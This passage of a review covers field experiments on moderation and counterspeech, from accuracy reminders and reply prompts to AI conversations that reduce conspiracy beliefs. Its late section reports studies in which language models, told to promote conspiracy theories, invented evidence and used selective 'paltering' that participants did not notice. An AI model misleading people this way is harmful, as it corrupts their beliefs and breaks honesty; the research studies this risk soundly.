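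The study first tested 40 combinations of messages and labels on 4,761 people, using an algorithm that gradually assigned more people to whatever had worked for similar participants. The most promising options then went into a conventional randomized test on 10,531 new people. In the control group, people wanted to share 46.6% of the false posts. A reminder about accuracy lowered this by 2.3 percentage points, or 4.9%, without reducing willingness to share true posts. Fact-check labels and links to related articles made no significant difference.

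Facebook's tips for spotting false news lowered false sharing by 2.0 points, almost as much as the reminder, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. In an analysis it had not preregistered, the team used the first stage to predict which message would work better for each person. It estimated that giving each person the better message would lower false sharing by 3.3 points. The tips suited about a fifth of participants better, and these people were less digitally literate on average. This fits the theory, because a reminder to consider accuracy is of little use to someone who can't tell which posts are false.

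The other trial, reported in *Inoculation against misinformation* (Athey, 2022), tested a five-day text-message course on about 9,000 people in Kenya. The course, developed with the nonprofit First Draft News, was meant to teach people to identify misinformation and avoid sharing it. One version covered misleading arguments, another emotional manipulation, and a third both. On average, the courses reduced the sharing of misinformation by 28% compared with no course, and the version on emotions did better than the one on arguments.

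| Trial | Outcome | Behavior or intention? | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, private message | Quality of news shared within 24 hours | Behavior | +2.1% to +4.8% |
| Lin and Pennycook, Facebook ads | People sharing misinformation within an hour | Behavior | −1.8% |
| Lin and Pennycook, Twitter ads, active sharers | Low-quality posts or protest hashtags shared | Behavior | −3.7% |
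| Jahani and colleagues, video ads | Hate posts over 20 weeks | Behavior | −2.5% |
| Offer-Westort and colleagues, chatbot | False posts people wanted to share | Intention | −4.9% |
| Athey, text-message course | False posts people said they would share | Intention | −28% |

The 28% figure stands out. A five-day course may well teach people more than an ad they can scroll past, but it also shows them which answer the researchers hope to hear. Participants in the chatbot trial also knew they were in a study, and Offer-Westort and colleagues acknowledge that this could have influenced their answers.

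Accuracy reminders allow a more direct comparison because researchers have tested them both in surveys and on real platforms. Lin and Pennycook put the usual reduction at 9 to 10% in surveys and 2.6 to 6.3% among recent sharers on platforms. Survey respondents overstating their intentions may not explain the whole gap. Everyone in a survey sees the reminder, but many people on a platform never notice the ad. Researchers also know exactly which survey headlines are false, while the classifiers and site ratings used on platforms misjudge some of what users share.

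## Prompts, posted rules, warnings and automatic removal

Accuracy ads appear at moments that have little to do with what people are about to post. A platform can intervene at a better moment because it can check a message before anyone else sees it and controls what happens to it afterwards. It can ask the user to reconsider, display the rules, warn of a suspension or delete the message.

Prompts, posted rules, warnings and automatic removal might each work by teaching users a rule, slowing them down with an extra step ("friction"), or making them fear punishment. Friction should stop working once the platform removes the extra step. A lesson should last longer, and fear should fade if no punishment follows.

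### Asking users to reconsider a reply

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) tested a prompt on 219,052 Twitter users over six weeks in early 2021. When a user pressed "Reply", a classifier scored the text. If it looked offensive, users in the treatment group were shown their reply again and asked whether they wanted to review it. They could then edit, delete or send it. Users in the control group saw no prompt. Human raters agreed that 95% of a sample of flagged replies were toxic, so few people got the prompt by mistake.

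Users sent 69% of the prompted replies as written, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. The team compared 100 revised replies with the originals and found that 37% were less offensive, 60% were just as offensive and 3% were more offensive. In 23% of the revised replies, the user had changed nothing of substance, and in 18% the user had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. The prompt therefore led users to cancel (9%) or tone down (8%) about 17% of all prompted replies.

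Over the six weeks, people in the treatment group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the control group's average of 6.20. Total replies did not fall, so the prompt did not work by making people tweet less.

Part of the effect came after the first prompt. Nobody had seen a prompt when they wrote their first flagged reply, and the two groups wrote almost equal numbers of those. From then on, the treatment group drafted 103,454 flagged replies and the control group 116,649, a difference of about 11%. The number of users who drafted at least five was 12.9% lower in the treatment group. (The paper's discussion puts this at 20%, but the counts in its results give 12.9%.)

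By these figures, users cancelled or made inoffensive about 0.32 replies each, and drafted another 0.12 fewer that would have been flagged. The total of 0.44 is close to the measured reduction of 0.40, so roughly three quarters of the benefit came from what users did when prompted. Some of the measured reduction may not be real, because Twitter counted offensive replies with the same classifier that triggered the prompts. If the classifier missed swear words disguised with asterisks, those replies would count as improvements and could account for up to a fifth of the effect.

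Friction explains most of these results well. The prompt threatened no penalty. Users cancelled 11% of replies at the first prompt and fewer at each later one, perhaps because they were learning to click through it. People who went on to receive five or more prompts were as likely to cancel their reply at the first prompt as people who received only one, so even habitual offenders sometimes reconsidered.

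Users may have written fewer offensive drafts later because they had learned what Twitter considered offensive, or because those who cancelled an insult also left the quarrel and had no reason to write another. The prompts continued throughout the six weeks, so the experiment cannot show whether the improvement would last without them. Katsaros and colleagues also expected users to delete fewer tweets after posting, because they thought the prompt would catch hasty remarks that people regret, but deletions did not change.

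### Checking drafts against a community's rules

Reddit's Post Guidance feature tells users which rule their draft breaks, whereas Twitter's prompt asked a general question. A community's volunteer moderators write the rules as text patterns, such as a requirement that every title end with a question mark. If a draft breaks a rule, Reddit shows a message while the user is still writing and can block the post until the user fixes it. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) tested the feature in 2023 on 97,616 people who began a post in one of 33 communities. Half of them had Post Guidance, and the team followed each person for 28 days.

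| Posts | Without Post Guidance | With Post Guidance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 85,421 | 80,593 | −6% |
| Submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 | −13% |
| Submitted and later removed | 30,232 | 21,995 | −27% |
| Submitted and not removed | 23,268 | 24,527 | +5% |

The feature reduced the number of removed posts by 8,237. In net terms, 6,978 of these (about 85%) correspond to posts that users never submitted, and 1,259 (about 15%) to additional posts that stayed up. The true split could differ, because some of the people who gave up may have had acceptable posts that a badly written rule blocked. Still, the feature seems to have reduced removals much more by keeping people from posting than by teaching them to follow the rules.

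Post Guidance also helped some users get around the rules. AutoModerator, Reddit's tool for removing posts by pattern, removed 35% fewer posts and comments in the treatment group, but human moderators removed about as many as before. Among users who submitted at least one post, moderators removed 18% more from those with Post Guidance. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that users who learn which word is forbidden can add punctuation to it to get past both the guidance and AutoModerator. The 18% figure excludes users who gave up on posting, so it no longer compares random groups, but the disguised swear words on Twitter suggest that such evasion is common.

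The team therefore distinguishes good-faith rule-breakers, who do not know the rules, from bad-faith ones, who do. Post Guidance mainly helps those acting in good faith. This limits what the experiment can show about abuse, because most people who post slurs already know that others object, unlike the many newcomers who don't know that a title needs a question mark. Text patterns also can't enforce a rule such as "be kind". The team proposes using language models for such rules, although this would give moderators less precise control.

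### Posting the rules at the top of a discussion

A community can also state its rules before anyone starts writing. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2019) describes a 2016 experiment in Reddit's r/science community, which then had 13.5 million subscribers. For 29 days in August and September, a bot posted a comment at the top of a random selection of 2,190 discussions of journal articles. Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* gives the text, which said that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic remarks and medical advice, and that the community had 1,200 moderators who encouraged respectful discussion.

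Without the posted rules, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of staying up. The rules raised this by about 8 percentage points. They also increased the number of newcomer comments by 70%.

Together, these two effects probably made more work for moderators. If a discussion without posted rules gets 100 newcomer comments, moderators remove about 48. With the rules, the same discussion would get 170 newcomer comments, and moderators would remove about 67. Acceptable comments would roughly double, from 52 to 103, but removals would also rise by about 40%. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, Matias (2016) found that removals of all comments, not only newcomers', rose by 36% in ordinary discussions.

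The earlier analysis also covered 24 live question-and-answer sessions with scientists, which are not among the 2,190 discussions. Posting the rules in those sessions cut newcomer comments by about 65%. This could be due to chance, since the sample was small, but the sessions also used a longer message with other instructions and an explanation of how experts could display their credentials. Matias suggests that newcomers may have had to scroll further to reach the discussion, or may have concluded that it was not for them. Posting rules may therefore encourage newcomers to comment in some settings and discourage them in others.

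The posted comment combined a list of rules with a threat of removal and a reminder that many moderators were watching, so the experiment can't separate the effect of learning the rules from that of fearing moderation. Fear alone is an unlikely explanation, because participation rose. Participation may also have risen because most of these discussions had very few comments and a bot's comment made them look more active. Posting a neutral comment in some discussions would have tested this.

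Matias randomized discussions rather than people, so could not tell whether individuals behaved better or different people chose to comment. The main outcome also covers every kind of removed comment, from jokes to harassment, so the experiment shows that posted rules improve compliance in general, but not how much they reduce abuse.

The review *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (2025) gives some reason to expect similar results elsewhere. It counts at least three field experiments, on Reddit, Nextdoor and Facebook, in which telling users what was expected of them reduced rule-breaking or other harmful behavior. General appeals seem to do less. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, showed 4,081 people one of several messages as they entered a simulated news feed. The messages invoked social norms, empathy, reputation or calm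 reflection, and none significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. People entering r/science, by contrast, read specific rules that moderators were visibly enforcing.

### Warning the followers of suspended users

People who know a rule may still doubt that it is enforced, and the suspension of an account they follow is good evidence that it is. Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues used this idea on Twitter in summer 2020 in *Short of Suspension*. They needed a list of each account's followers before it disappeared, so they had to predict suspensions. They monitored 5,754 recently created accounts that had used hateful language, and Twitter suspended 59 of them within two weeks. From the followers of 27 of the suspended accounts, they selected 4,327 people who used hateful terms in at least 3% of their tweets.

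Everyone outside the control group received one public tweet from an account with about 100 followers. It said that an account they followed had been suspended, that hateful language was the suspected reason, and that the same could happen to them. In the following week, the share of their tweets that contained hateful language fell by 0.7 percentage points, a tenth of the 7% average. The typical participant tweeted about eight times a day, so this is one fewer hateful tweet that week for every two or three people warned. The team found no effect after a month.

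The six versions of the warning stressed the consequences of a suspension, the credibility of the threat or the legitimacy of the sender, each to a high or low degree. The version that sounded most legitimate reduced hateful language the most. According to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021), this version included the phrase "every right to express yourself" before mentioning suspension, and politely worded warnings reduced hateful language by 15 to 20%. But the differences between the versions were small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that politeness works better.

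The details only weakly support the obvious explanation, that people feared suspension. The warnings that stressed the consequences of suspension had the weakest effects, though they should have worked well if people were weighing up the penalty. People with many followers had more to lose, but they did not respond more strongly. Anonymous users did not respond less, although the team had expected them to feel harder to catch. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warning may instead have made people think about their language, much as an accuracy prompt makes them think about truth. As with the private accuracy messages, any unexpected message from a stranger might also have had some effect.

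The warning that failed in the experiment by Hangartner and colleagues mentioned only the reactions of friends and family. The threat of losing an account may be more persuasive, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to show whether it is.

Followers of a single suspended account made up 1,889 of the 4,327 participants, so the result also depends heavily on one online circle.

### Deleting a comment and telling its author

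On Facebook, automatic moderation can delete a comment almost as soon as it appears, and the author gets an official warning rather than a stranger's opinion. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied 412 million public comments that adults in the United States posted between June and August 2022. They compared people whose comments scored just above the threshold for deletion with people whose comments scored just below it. Facebook mostly hid the comments below the threshold, so that other users saw them only if they changed a setting.

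The table gives the estimates for people with no recent violations. A "violation" here means a comment that Facebook hid or deleted.

| Days after the deletion | Fewer violations per person | Fewer comments and posts per person |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.12 | 4.6 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 5.7 |
| 21 | 0.20 | 4.0 (not significant) |
| 28 | 0.19 | 2.0 (not significant) |

People just below the threshold averaged 0.23 violations and 13 comments in the first week, so these effects mean that deletion roughly halved violations and cut commenting by about a third. By the fourth week, the effect on commenting had largely gone, but the effect on violations remained. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules without driving them away.

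They also describe the effect on violations as long-lasting, but the table offers little evidence that people were still behaving better in the fourth week. The figures are cumulative, like Munger's averages for slurs. About 60% of the four-week reduction had happened by day 7, and the reduction did not grow after day 21. People apparently did not commit extra violations later to make up for the ones they had avoided. The later estimates are also less certain, because the team could follow fewer people for that long.

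Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on its author. The samples were large enough that the 95% confidence interval for the first week excludes a reduction of more than 0.011 violations per person, which is less than a tenth of the effect of deletion.

Deletion probably worked where hiding did not because Facebook warns people when it deletes their comments, and people cannot learn from or fear a penalty they do not notice. The evidence for this is indirect, though. Comments near the deletion threshold were more likely to be violent than those near the hiding threshold, and their authors may have responded differently to any intervention.

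Warnings could work by teaching people the rules or by making them fear punishment. If fear is the reason, harsher penalties should have a larger effect. Facebook also suspended people for a day if they had broken the rules once before. In the first week, not counting the day of suspension, this reduced violations by 0.11 per person, about the same as a warning alone. But these people had already ignored one warning, so they may have been harder to influence. Better evidence for learning comes from two earlier studies cited by Katsaros and colleagues, in which people who received explanations or lessons about the rules after a removal later had fewer posts removed.

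In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deletion also prevented about 0.9 later violations by people other than the comment's author. It had no clear effect in longer threads. The other people in the shorter threads probably did not learn from the deletion and were probably not scared by it, because Facebook leaves no sign that a deleted comment existed. The warned author may have dropped out of the argument, leaving the others with less to fight about. It is also possible that violations fell because nobody could answer the comment in kind, but this explanation is weaker because most people would not have seen the comment if Facebook had only hidden it.

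### Hiding abuse from its readers

Hiding a comment might still improve behavior if people become less abusive when they see less abuse. In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) report two randomized trials of this idea, each with 100,000 users, on Nextdoor, a social network where neighbors join under their real names.

In the first experiment, in 2022, Nextdoor hid offensive comments only after a user had reported them. By then, many people had read them, and views of offensive comments fell by 12%. In the second, which began in November 2023, Nextdoor scored posts and comments as soon as they appeared and kept the offensive ones out of the treatment group's feeds. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Even so, people did not visit the site more, join in more or write fewer offensive posts over the next 60 days.

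This is strong evidence about visits and ordinary activity, but much weaker evidence about abuse, which was very rare in these samples. In the first trial, the average user wrote about 0.012 offensive comments in the 30 days after joining the experiment. The smallest effect Grüning and Katsaros could reliably detect was 0.02 standard deviations. For offensive comments, that is about 0.007 per user, or more than half of the average, so the trial could easily have missed a reduction of a third.

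Neither the Facebook study nor the Nextdoor trials found a benefit, but they also differ in whom they tested. The Facebook study tested whether hiding people's comments changes the people who wrote them, while the Nextdoor trials tested whether it changes the readers who would otherwise have seen them.

Showing people less toxic content does seem to reduce how much of it they share. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a large experiment that altered the algorithm behind users' personalized feeds. People whose feeds changed shared 20% fewer toxic posts over a month, and those who had been most interested in such posts shared 34% fewer. This need not conflict with the Nextdoor result, because keeping toxic posts out of people's feeds stops them from sharing those posts but not from writing insults of their own. The change also reduced use of the platform, and people drawn to toxic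 content were more likely to leave, which may account for some of the drop in sharing.

### What a platform can do that an outsider cannot

Every intervention in this section except the suspension warnings required some control over the site. An outside bot can't hold back a reply, block a draft or delete a comment. Reddit's moderators can do some of these things, which is how Matias could run an experiment there without working for the company.

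A platform can also back a warning with a penalty. In the study by Ferrali and Larreguy, activists reported harassers to Twitter, which did nothing, and the harassment continued. Yildirim and colleagues could not suspend anyone and had to guess why Twitter had suspended the accounts they mentioned in their warnings. Twitter knew the reasons, had every follower list and could have sent such warnings automatically. The team had to warn users publicly because Twitter let them send private messages only to users who accepted messages from strangers.

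Yildirim and colleagues found no sign that the warnings backfired, but they point out that people might react worse to a warning from a large corporation than to one from a concerned stranger. Warnings that name the suspended person would also publicize any suspension that Twitter had made by mistake. The team suggests leaving out the name, though it did not test whether warnings without it would work as well.

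### Evidence that platforms produce about themselves

A company that runs experiments on its own site decides what to test and publish. Grüning and Katsaros write that most public evidence on such measures comes from corporate blog posts and press interviews with few details. A company has little reason to publicize a feature that failed, so published results probably make these tools look better than they are. The Nextdoor trials are an exception.

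Platform employees ran some of the experiments. Three Twitter employees wrote the Twitter study, and the company paid for it. Reddit staff invited some of the 33 communities to use Post Guidance and helped some moderators improve their rules, so a community that adopts the feature without help may see less benefit.

The choice of measure can also make a product look more effective than it is. Yildirim and colleagues quote Twitter's report that, in an earlier test of its prompts, 34% of the people prompted revised their reply or did not send it. The equivalent figure in the published experiment is 31%, but only about half of those replies were cancelled or became less offensive.

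*VLM as Policy* (2025) describes an AI system that moderates videos on the Chinese platform Kuaishou and reports that users complained about fewer videos in a randomized test. The system reviewed videos with more than five complaints and stopped promoting those it classified as breaking the rules, so a drop in complaints was almost guaranteed. The drop shows that viewers saw less of what they disliked, but not that uploaders changed their behavior.

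## Language models as repliers and as conversation partners

In most experiments so far, people wrote the messages in advance, and everyone in a group received much the same text. A language model can write a new reply to each post, or argue with someone over several rounds. In experiments, single replies on X did little good and may have done some harm, while conversations lasting a few minutes lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth.

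### Tailored replies to hateful posts

Bär and colleagues tested single replies on X in June and July 2024. They studied 2,664 users who had each written a hateful post, not counting retweets and replies, and had posted at least five times in the previous week. The team randomly assigned these users to five groups of about 530. One group received no reply. Users in the other four each received one public reply, which was either generic or tailored and either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences.

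The team picked each generic reply at random from five standard texts for each approach, modelled on the messages of Hangartner and colleagues. For the tailored replies, the team gave Llama 3 70B the post and instructions to consider why it was harmful, think about either the feelings of the people attacked or the personal and professional consequences for the post's author, and then write 30 to 40 words in a respectful tone.

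| Group | Deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in average toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Generic empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Tailored empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Generic warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Tailored warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

Only the generic warning significantly reduced later hateful posts, by 1.03 per user, or 11% (p = 0.022). Both empathy replies seemed to make people less likely to delete the original post. After adjustment for users' earlier behavior and other characteristics, the deletion rate fell by 2.6 percentage points with generic empathy (p = 0.055) and by 2.9 points with tailored empathy (p = 0.035).

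Tailoring did not help with either warnings or empathy. Users who received a tailored warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who received a generic one (p = 0.032), and tailored empathy raised toxicity by 2.8 points relative to generic empathy (p = 0.048).

The paper's title says that generative AI may backfire, but these two results compare the AI's replies with standard texts. Compared with no reply, the tailored warning made almost no difference to hateful posts, and neither tailored reply significantly changed toxicity. The only significant harm relative to no reply was a drop in deletions after tailored empathy. Generic empathy, which no AI wrote, lowered deletions nearly as much, so the appeal to empathy may be more of a problem than the AI.

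All of these results are fragile because the team did not adjust for making 12 comparisons with the control group (four replies times three outcomes). If no reply had any effect, 12 independent tests would still have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result (1 − 0.95^12). A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.004, and none of the reported values comes close.

The drop in deletions is a little more convincing because it appeared in both empathy groups. About 38 users in the control group deleted their post, compared with about 20 in each empathy group. If the two empathy groups are combined, a raw gap that large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred, although the gap is smaller after adjustment.

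#### The conflict with earlier findings

Empathetic messages had the best record in the earlier experiments, raising deletions by about 3 to 8 percentage points. The p-value for generic empathy in the 2024 experiment implies a 95% confidence interval of about −5.3 to +0.1 points, which excludes even a 3-point gain.

Bär and colleagues suggest that X had become more hostile, so users had less to fear from behaving badly. They doubt that their sample was too small to detect a benefit, because it was larger than those of earlier studies. But they divided it among five groups, each about the size of the control group in Hangartner's experiment. Groups of that size could hide a modest benefit of the warnings, though this would not explain why deletions fell after empathetic replies.

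The team attributes the poor results of tailoring to users recognizing machine-written text and resisting it or feeling deceived, but it did not ask users whether they had noticed. People wrote all the generic replies and a model wrote all the tailored ones, so the study cannot separate the effect of authorship from that of tailoring. That would have required tailored replies by people and generic replies by the model as well. The model's instructions could also explain the results, because a reply that explains why a post is harmful may read as more of a lecture than a short standard rebuke does.

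Llama 3 is far behind the models of late 2026, so the experiment is poor evidence of what a current model could do, though the team also tried GPT-4 and saw no difference in the quality of the replies. A newer model might sound more natural, but it would still have only about 40 words to influence someone who had not asked for a reply. The experiment also provides little evidence of how an unsupervised bot would perform, because people supervised the whole process.

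The more recent *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports better results for tailoring. It compares replies that draw on the user's profile, the conversation or the community's norms. However, it measures how people rate the replies, not what the author of the hateful post does next.

### A labelled bot on Polish Twitter

Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, had already tried a more automated system. For almost four weeks in August and September 2023, their software searched Polish Twitter four times a day for hateful tweets about Ukrainian refugees. GPT-4 then drafted replies of up to 200 characters, using the most relevant of 23 articles the team had checked. The team disclosed that the account was a bot.

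The system cost only about five cents a reply, but it needed supervision. Human reviewers rejected 406 of 1,282 drafts. In 238 of these cases, the tweet was not hateful, so without the reviewers nearly one reply in five would have rebuked someone by mistake. Most of the other 168 drafts were poor, off-topic or controversial, or contained invented facts.

The team replied to 753 tweets and compared them with 729 that received no reply. Its main measure was new likes per new view. Among tweets that started a discussion and gained at least 10 views, the bot's reply reduced this rate from about 35 likes per 1,000 views to 27, a fall of 23% (p = 0.027). The team tested three other groups of tweets, and none showed a significant change. Two of those groups included only tweets that gained at least 100 views, where any benefit would matter more.

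These groups depend on how many views a tweet gained after the bot replied, which weakens the randomization, as also happened in the Reddit experiment by Hemphill and colleagues. There were four groups to choose from, so the 23% figure is not a reliable estimate, but it is promising enough to test again. The effect is in the same direction as the fall in likes that Gennaro and colleagues found after replies written by people.

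The bot also started arguments. In the same group of tweets, replies from other users rose from about 3 to 8 per 1,000 views. Podolak and colleagues suspect that many came from the tweet's author or from people already following the subject. Bot replies that linked to a source drew 24% more responses than those without a link, but the links did not reduce likes any further. Typical views did not rise, so the arguments do not seem to have spread the hateful tweets.

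The experiment tests whether a reply can make readers less approving of a hateful tweet. It does not show whether a reply makes anyone less hateful, because the team did not track what the people who posted the hateful tweets did afterwards.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

The strongest results for language models come from conversations that people agreed to join. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which took 8.4 minutes on average. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

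The researchers gave the model each treatment group participant's own reasons for believing the theory and told it to argue against the theory. The control group discussed an unrelated subject with the model. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and 27.4% of the treatment group finished below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In a second experiment, belief fell by 12.3 points. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who called the theory extremely important to them.

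The data behind these originally published figures contained errors. *Science*, which published the study, later issued a formal warning, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. In it, Phelan wrote that the screening rules described in the paper did not match those in the analysis, and that a programming error had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026, which leave 2,044 people in the main analyses. The reduction is still about 20%, and the effect is still present after two months.

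Other evidence makes it unlikely that the errors caused the result. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the finding in two experiments of their own. The later studies described below also found effects of similar size, though several of the same researchers worked on them.

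#### Prejudice and elections

Beliefs tied to prejudice or party loyalty should be harder to change. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested this in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a January 2025 study of 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory. Some debated the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and others talked to it about working from home. A third group read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

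The debate, which offered arguments and evidence, lowered belief by 13.1 points relative to the chat about work and by 9.3 points relative to the bare label. The label alone therefore lowered belief by about 4 points, less than a third of the debate's effect. This comparison is directly relevant to counterspeech because a label without arguments is much like a one-line rebuke.

Attitudes toward Jews did not improve on average. Among the 266 participants who began with an unfavorable view, ratings rose by 7.3 points out of 100 relative to the control group. ADL (2025), the anti-hate organization that supported the study, reported this in its press release headline as a 25% improvement for this group. The debates were somewhat less effective for people with the most antisemitic views, who would be the main targets of such a program.

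Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments before the 2024 US election with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had tainted the 2020 election. An AI answered each person's specific claims, and in one version it also tailored its arguments to the person's values. Both versions reduced belief more than an unrelated chat or a plain statement that the claim was wrong, but appealing to values produced no significant further reduction. The largest drops were among the strongest deniers, whose belief also had the most room to fall.

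#### How long the change lasts

Costello, Pennycook and Rand contacted participants in their first experiment again after 10 days and after two months. By two months, average belief in the treatment group had changed by only an estimated 0.03 points since the end of the conversation (95% confidence interval −2.24 to +2.31). When the researchers assumed that the 14% who did not respond had returned to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 points. Few other interventions in this field have had effects that lasted so well over two months, though the outcome here was a survey answer.

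The figure was lower in the antisemitism study, where Rabb and colleagues estimate that 49% of the effect remained about five weeks later, when 896 of the 1,224 participants returned. Belief in the debate group had fallen from 82.3 to 67.4 and then risen only to 70.3, so the group kept 80% of its drop. The effect shrank mainly because belief in the control group had also declined by then. Participants had to endorse a theory to enter the study, and some had probably rated it higher that day than they usually would.

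The 49% figure comes from the same kind of calculation as the 75% figure for the Nigerian celebrity videos. Random variation in people's ratings lowers this kind of estimate, so 49% may be too low. A direct comparison of the groups at follow-up still found a significant effect on belief in the theories, but not on attitudes toward Jews among people whose attitudes were unfavorable at the start.

### The same method can promote falsehoods

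A model that can argue people out of a false belief may also be able to argue them into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory and, in all but the third experiment, allowed it to invent evidence.

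| Model and instructions | Belief after arguments for the theory | Belief after arguments against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

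GPT-4o was about as good at raising belief in the theories as at lowering it, so arguing for the truth gave it little advantage. Its standard safeguards made almost no difference. Arguments against the theories did produce more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people's belief changed by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

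Participants did not seem to notice that the model was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated its arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than its arguments against it, and found the model less adversarial when it argued for the theory. They had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the misleading arguments supported something they already suspected.

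#### What the accuracy instruction does

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. With this instruction, its arguments for the theories raised belief by 4.6 points rather than 11.9, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before.

The instruction weakened the misleading version in two ways. In 14.8% of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as told, and often ended up arguing against it. Those conversations lowered belief by an average of 14.4 points. For the overall average to be 4.55, belief in the other 85.2% must have risen by about

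(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 = 7.8 points

The reduction from 11.9 to 4.55 is about 7.4 points. About 4.1 points come from the model being less persuasive when it argued for the theory, and 3.3 from the conversations in which it did not argue for it. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to those conversations, but by this arithmetic the model's lower persuasiveness mattered slightly more.

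A model that mostly told the truth still raised belief by 7.8 points, which is substantial. It could select suggestive facts and leave out the context that would explain them, a practice called paltering. Across the first three experiments, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 5 to 12 points. Checking a model's statements one by one would therefore miss much of the deception.

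The researchers compared results under the accuracy instruction with those of an earlier experiment, rather than randomly assigning the instruction within a single experiment. Participants who talked to the instructed model were also about 11 years younger on average than those who had talked to the standard model. Still, the large drop in false claims and the unchanged effect of arguments against the theories make it likely that the instruction was responsible.

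The newest models in the table changed people's beliefs more than GPT-4o did, in both directions. Greater skill may not be the only reason, because these models also wrote about twice as much and the researchers recruited their participants separately. Claude's arguments for the theories contained half as many false claims as Gemini's or Grok's but raised belief at least as much.

GPT-5.2 was the exception. When told to promote a theory, it usually argued against it, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. Unlike the other three companies, its developer had evidently built in something like the effect of the accuracy instruction by default.

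#### Corrections and what people would post

After each misleading conversation, GPT-4o rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its level before the misleading conversation. This is an encouraging sign that people are willing to change their minds again, but someone misled by a chatbot at home will rarely get a point-by-point correction minutes later.

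The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to rate how likely they would be to share it. Here, arguments against the theory did have more effect than arguments for it. After arguments against the theory, the proportion willing to post in favor of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22.2 points. After arguments for the theory from Claude or Grok, the proportion willing to post in favor rose by only about 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant.

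Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation. For ethical reasons, nobody published anything, so the result measures only intentions. Accuracy reminders looked more effective in surveys than on real platforms, and the same could be true of this result.

### Why conversations seem to work better

The two groups of experiments differ in almost every respect, so the gap between their results does not reveal which difference matters.

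| | Single replies on X | Debunking conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Users did not ask for a reply | Participants agreed to a study and a chat |
| Length | One reply of a sentence or a few | Several rounds, usually 5 to 10 minutes |
| Evidence | A moral appeal, a warning or a brief fact | Detailed answers to the person's own reasons |
| Audience | Anyone reading the thread | Nobody else |
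| Outcome | Deletions, later posts, likes | Belief on a scale from 0 to 100 |

Evidence is the explanation for the conversations' effect with the best experimental support. In the antisemitism study, a plain label shown to the same kind of people, in private and with their consent, had much less effect than the debate. *Just the facts* varied the conversations in eight ways with 1,297 people, and most of the changes made little difference to the effect. Rabb and colleagues cite this research for the conclusion that the facts account for most of the effect.

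Facts may matter more in these conversations because a conspiracy theory is a claim about the world, whereas a slur often contains no claim to refute. The reasons people give for their theories also vary too much for any standard text to answer them all. In the antisemitism study, 60% of the claims that participants made in support of the Great Replacement theory, which alleges a plot to replace white Christians, came from only one person each. Llama 3, by contrast, was given only a single hateful post, with no information about why its author held those views.

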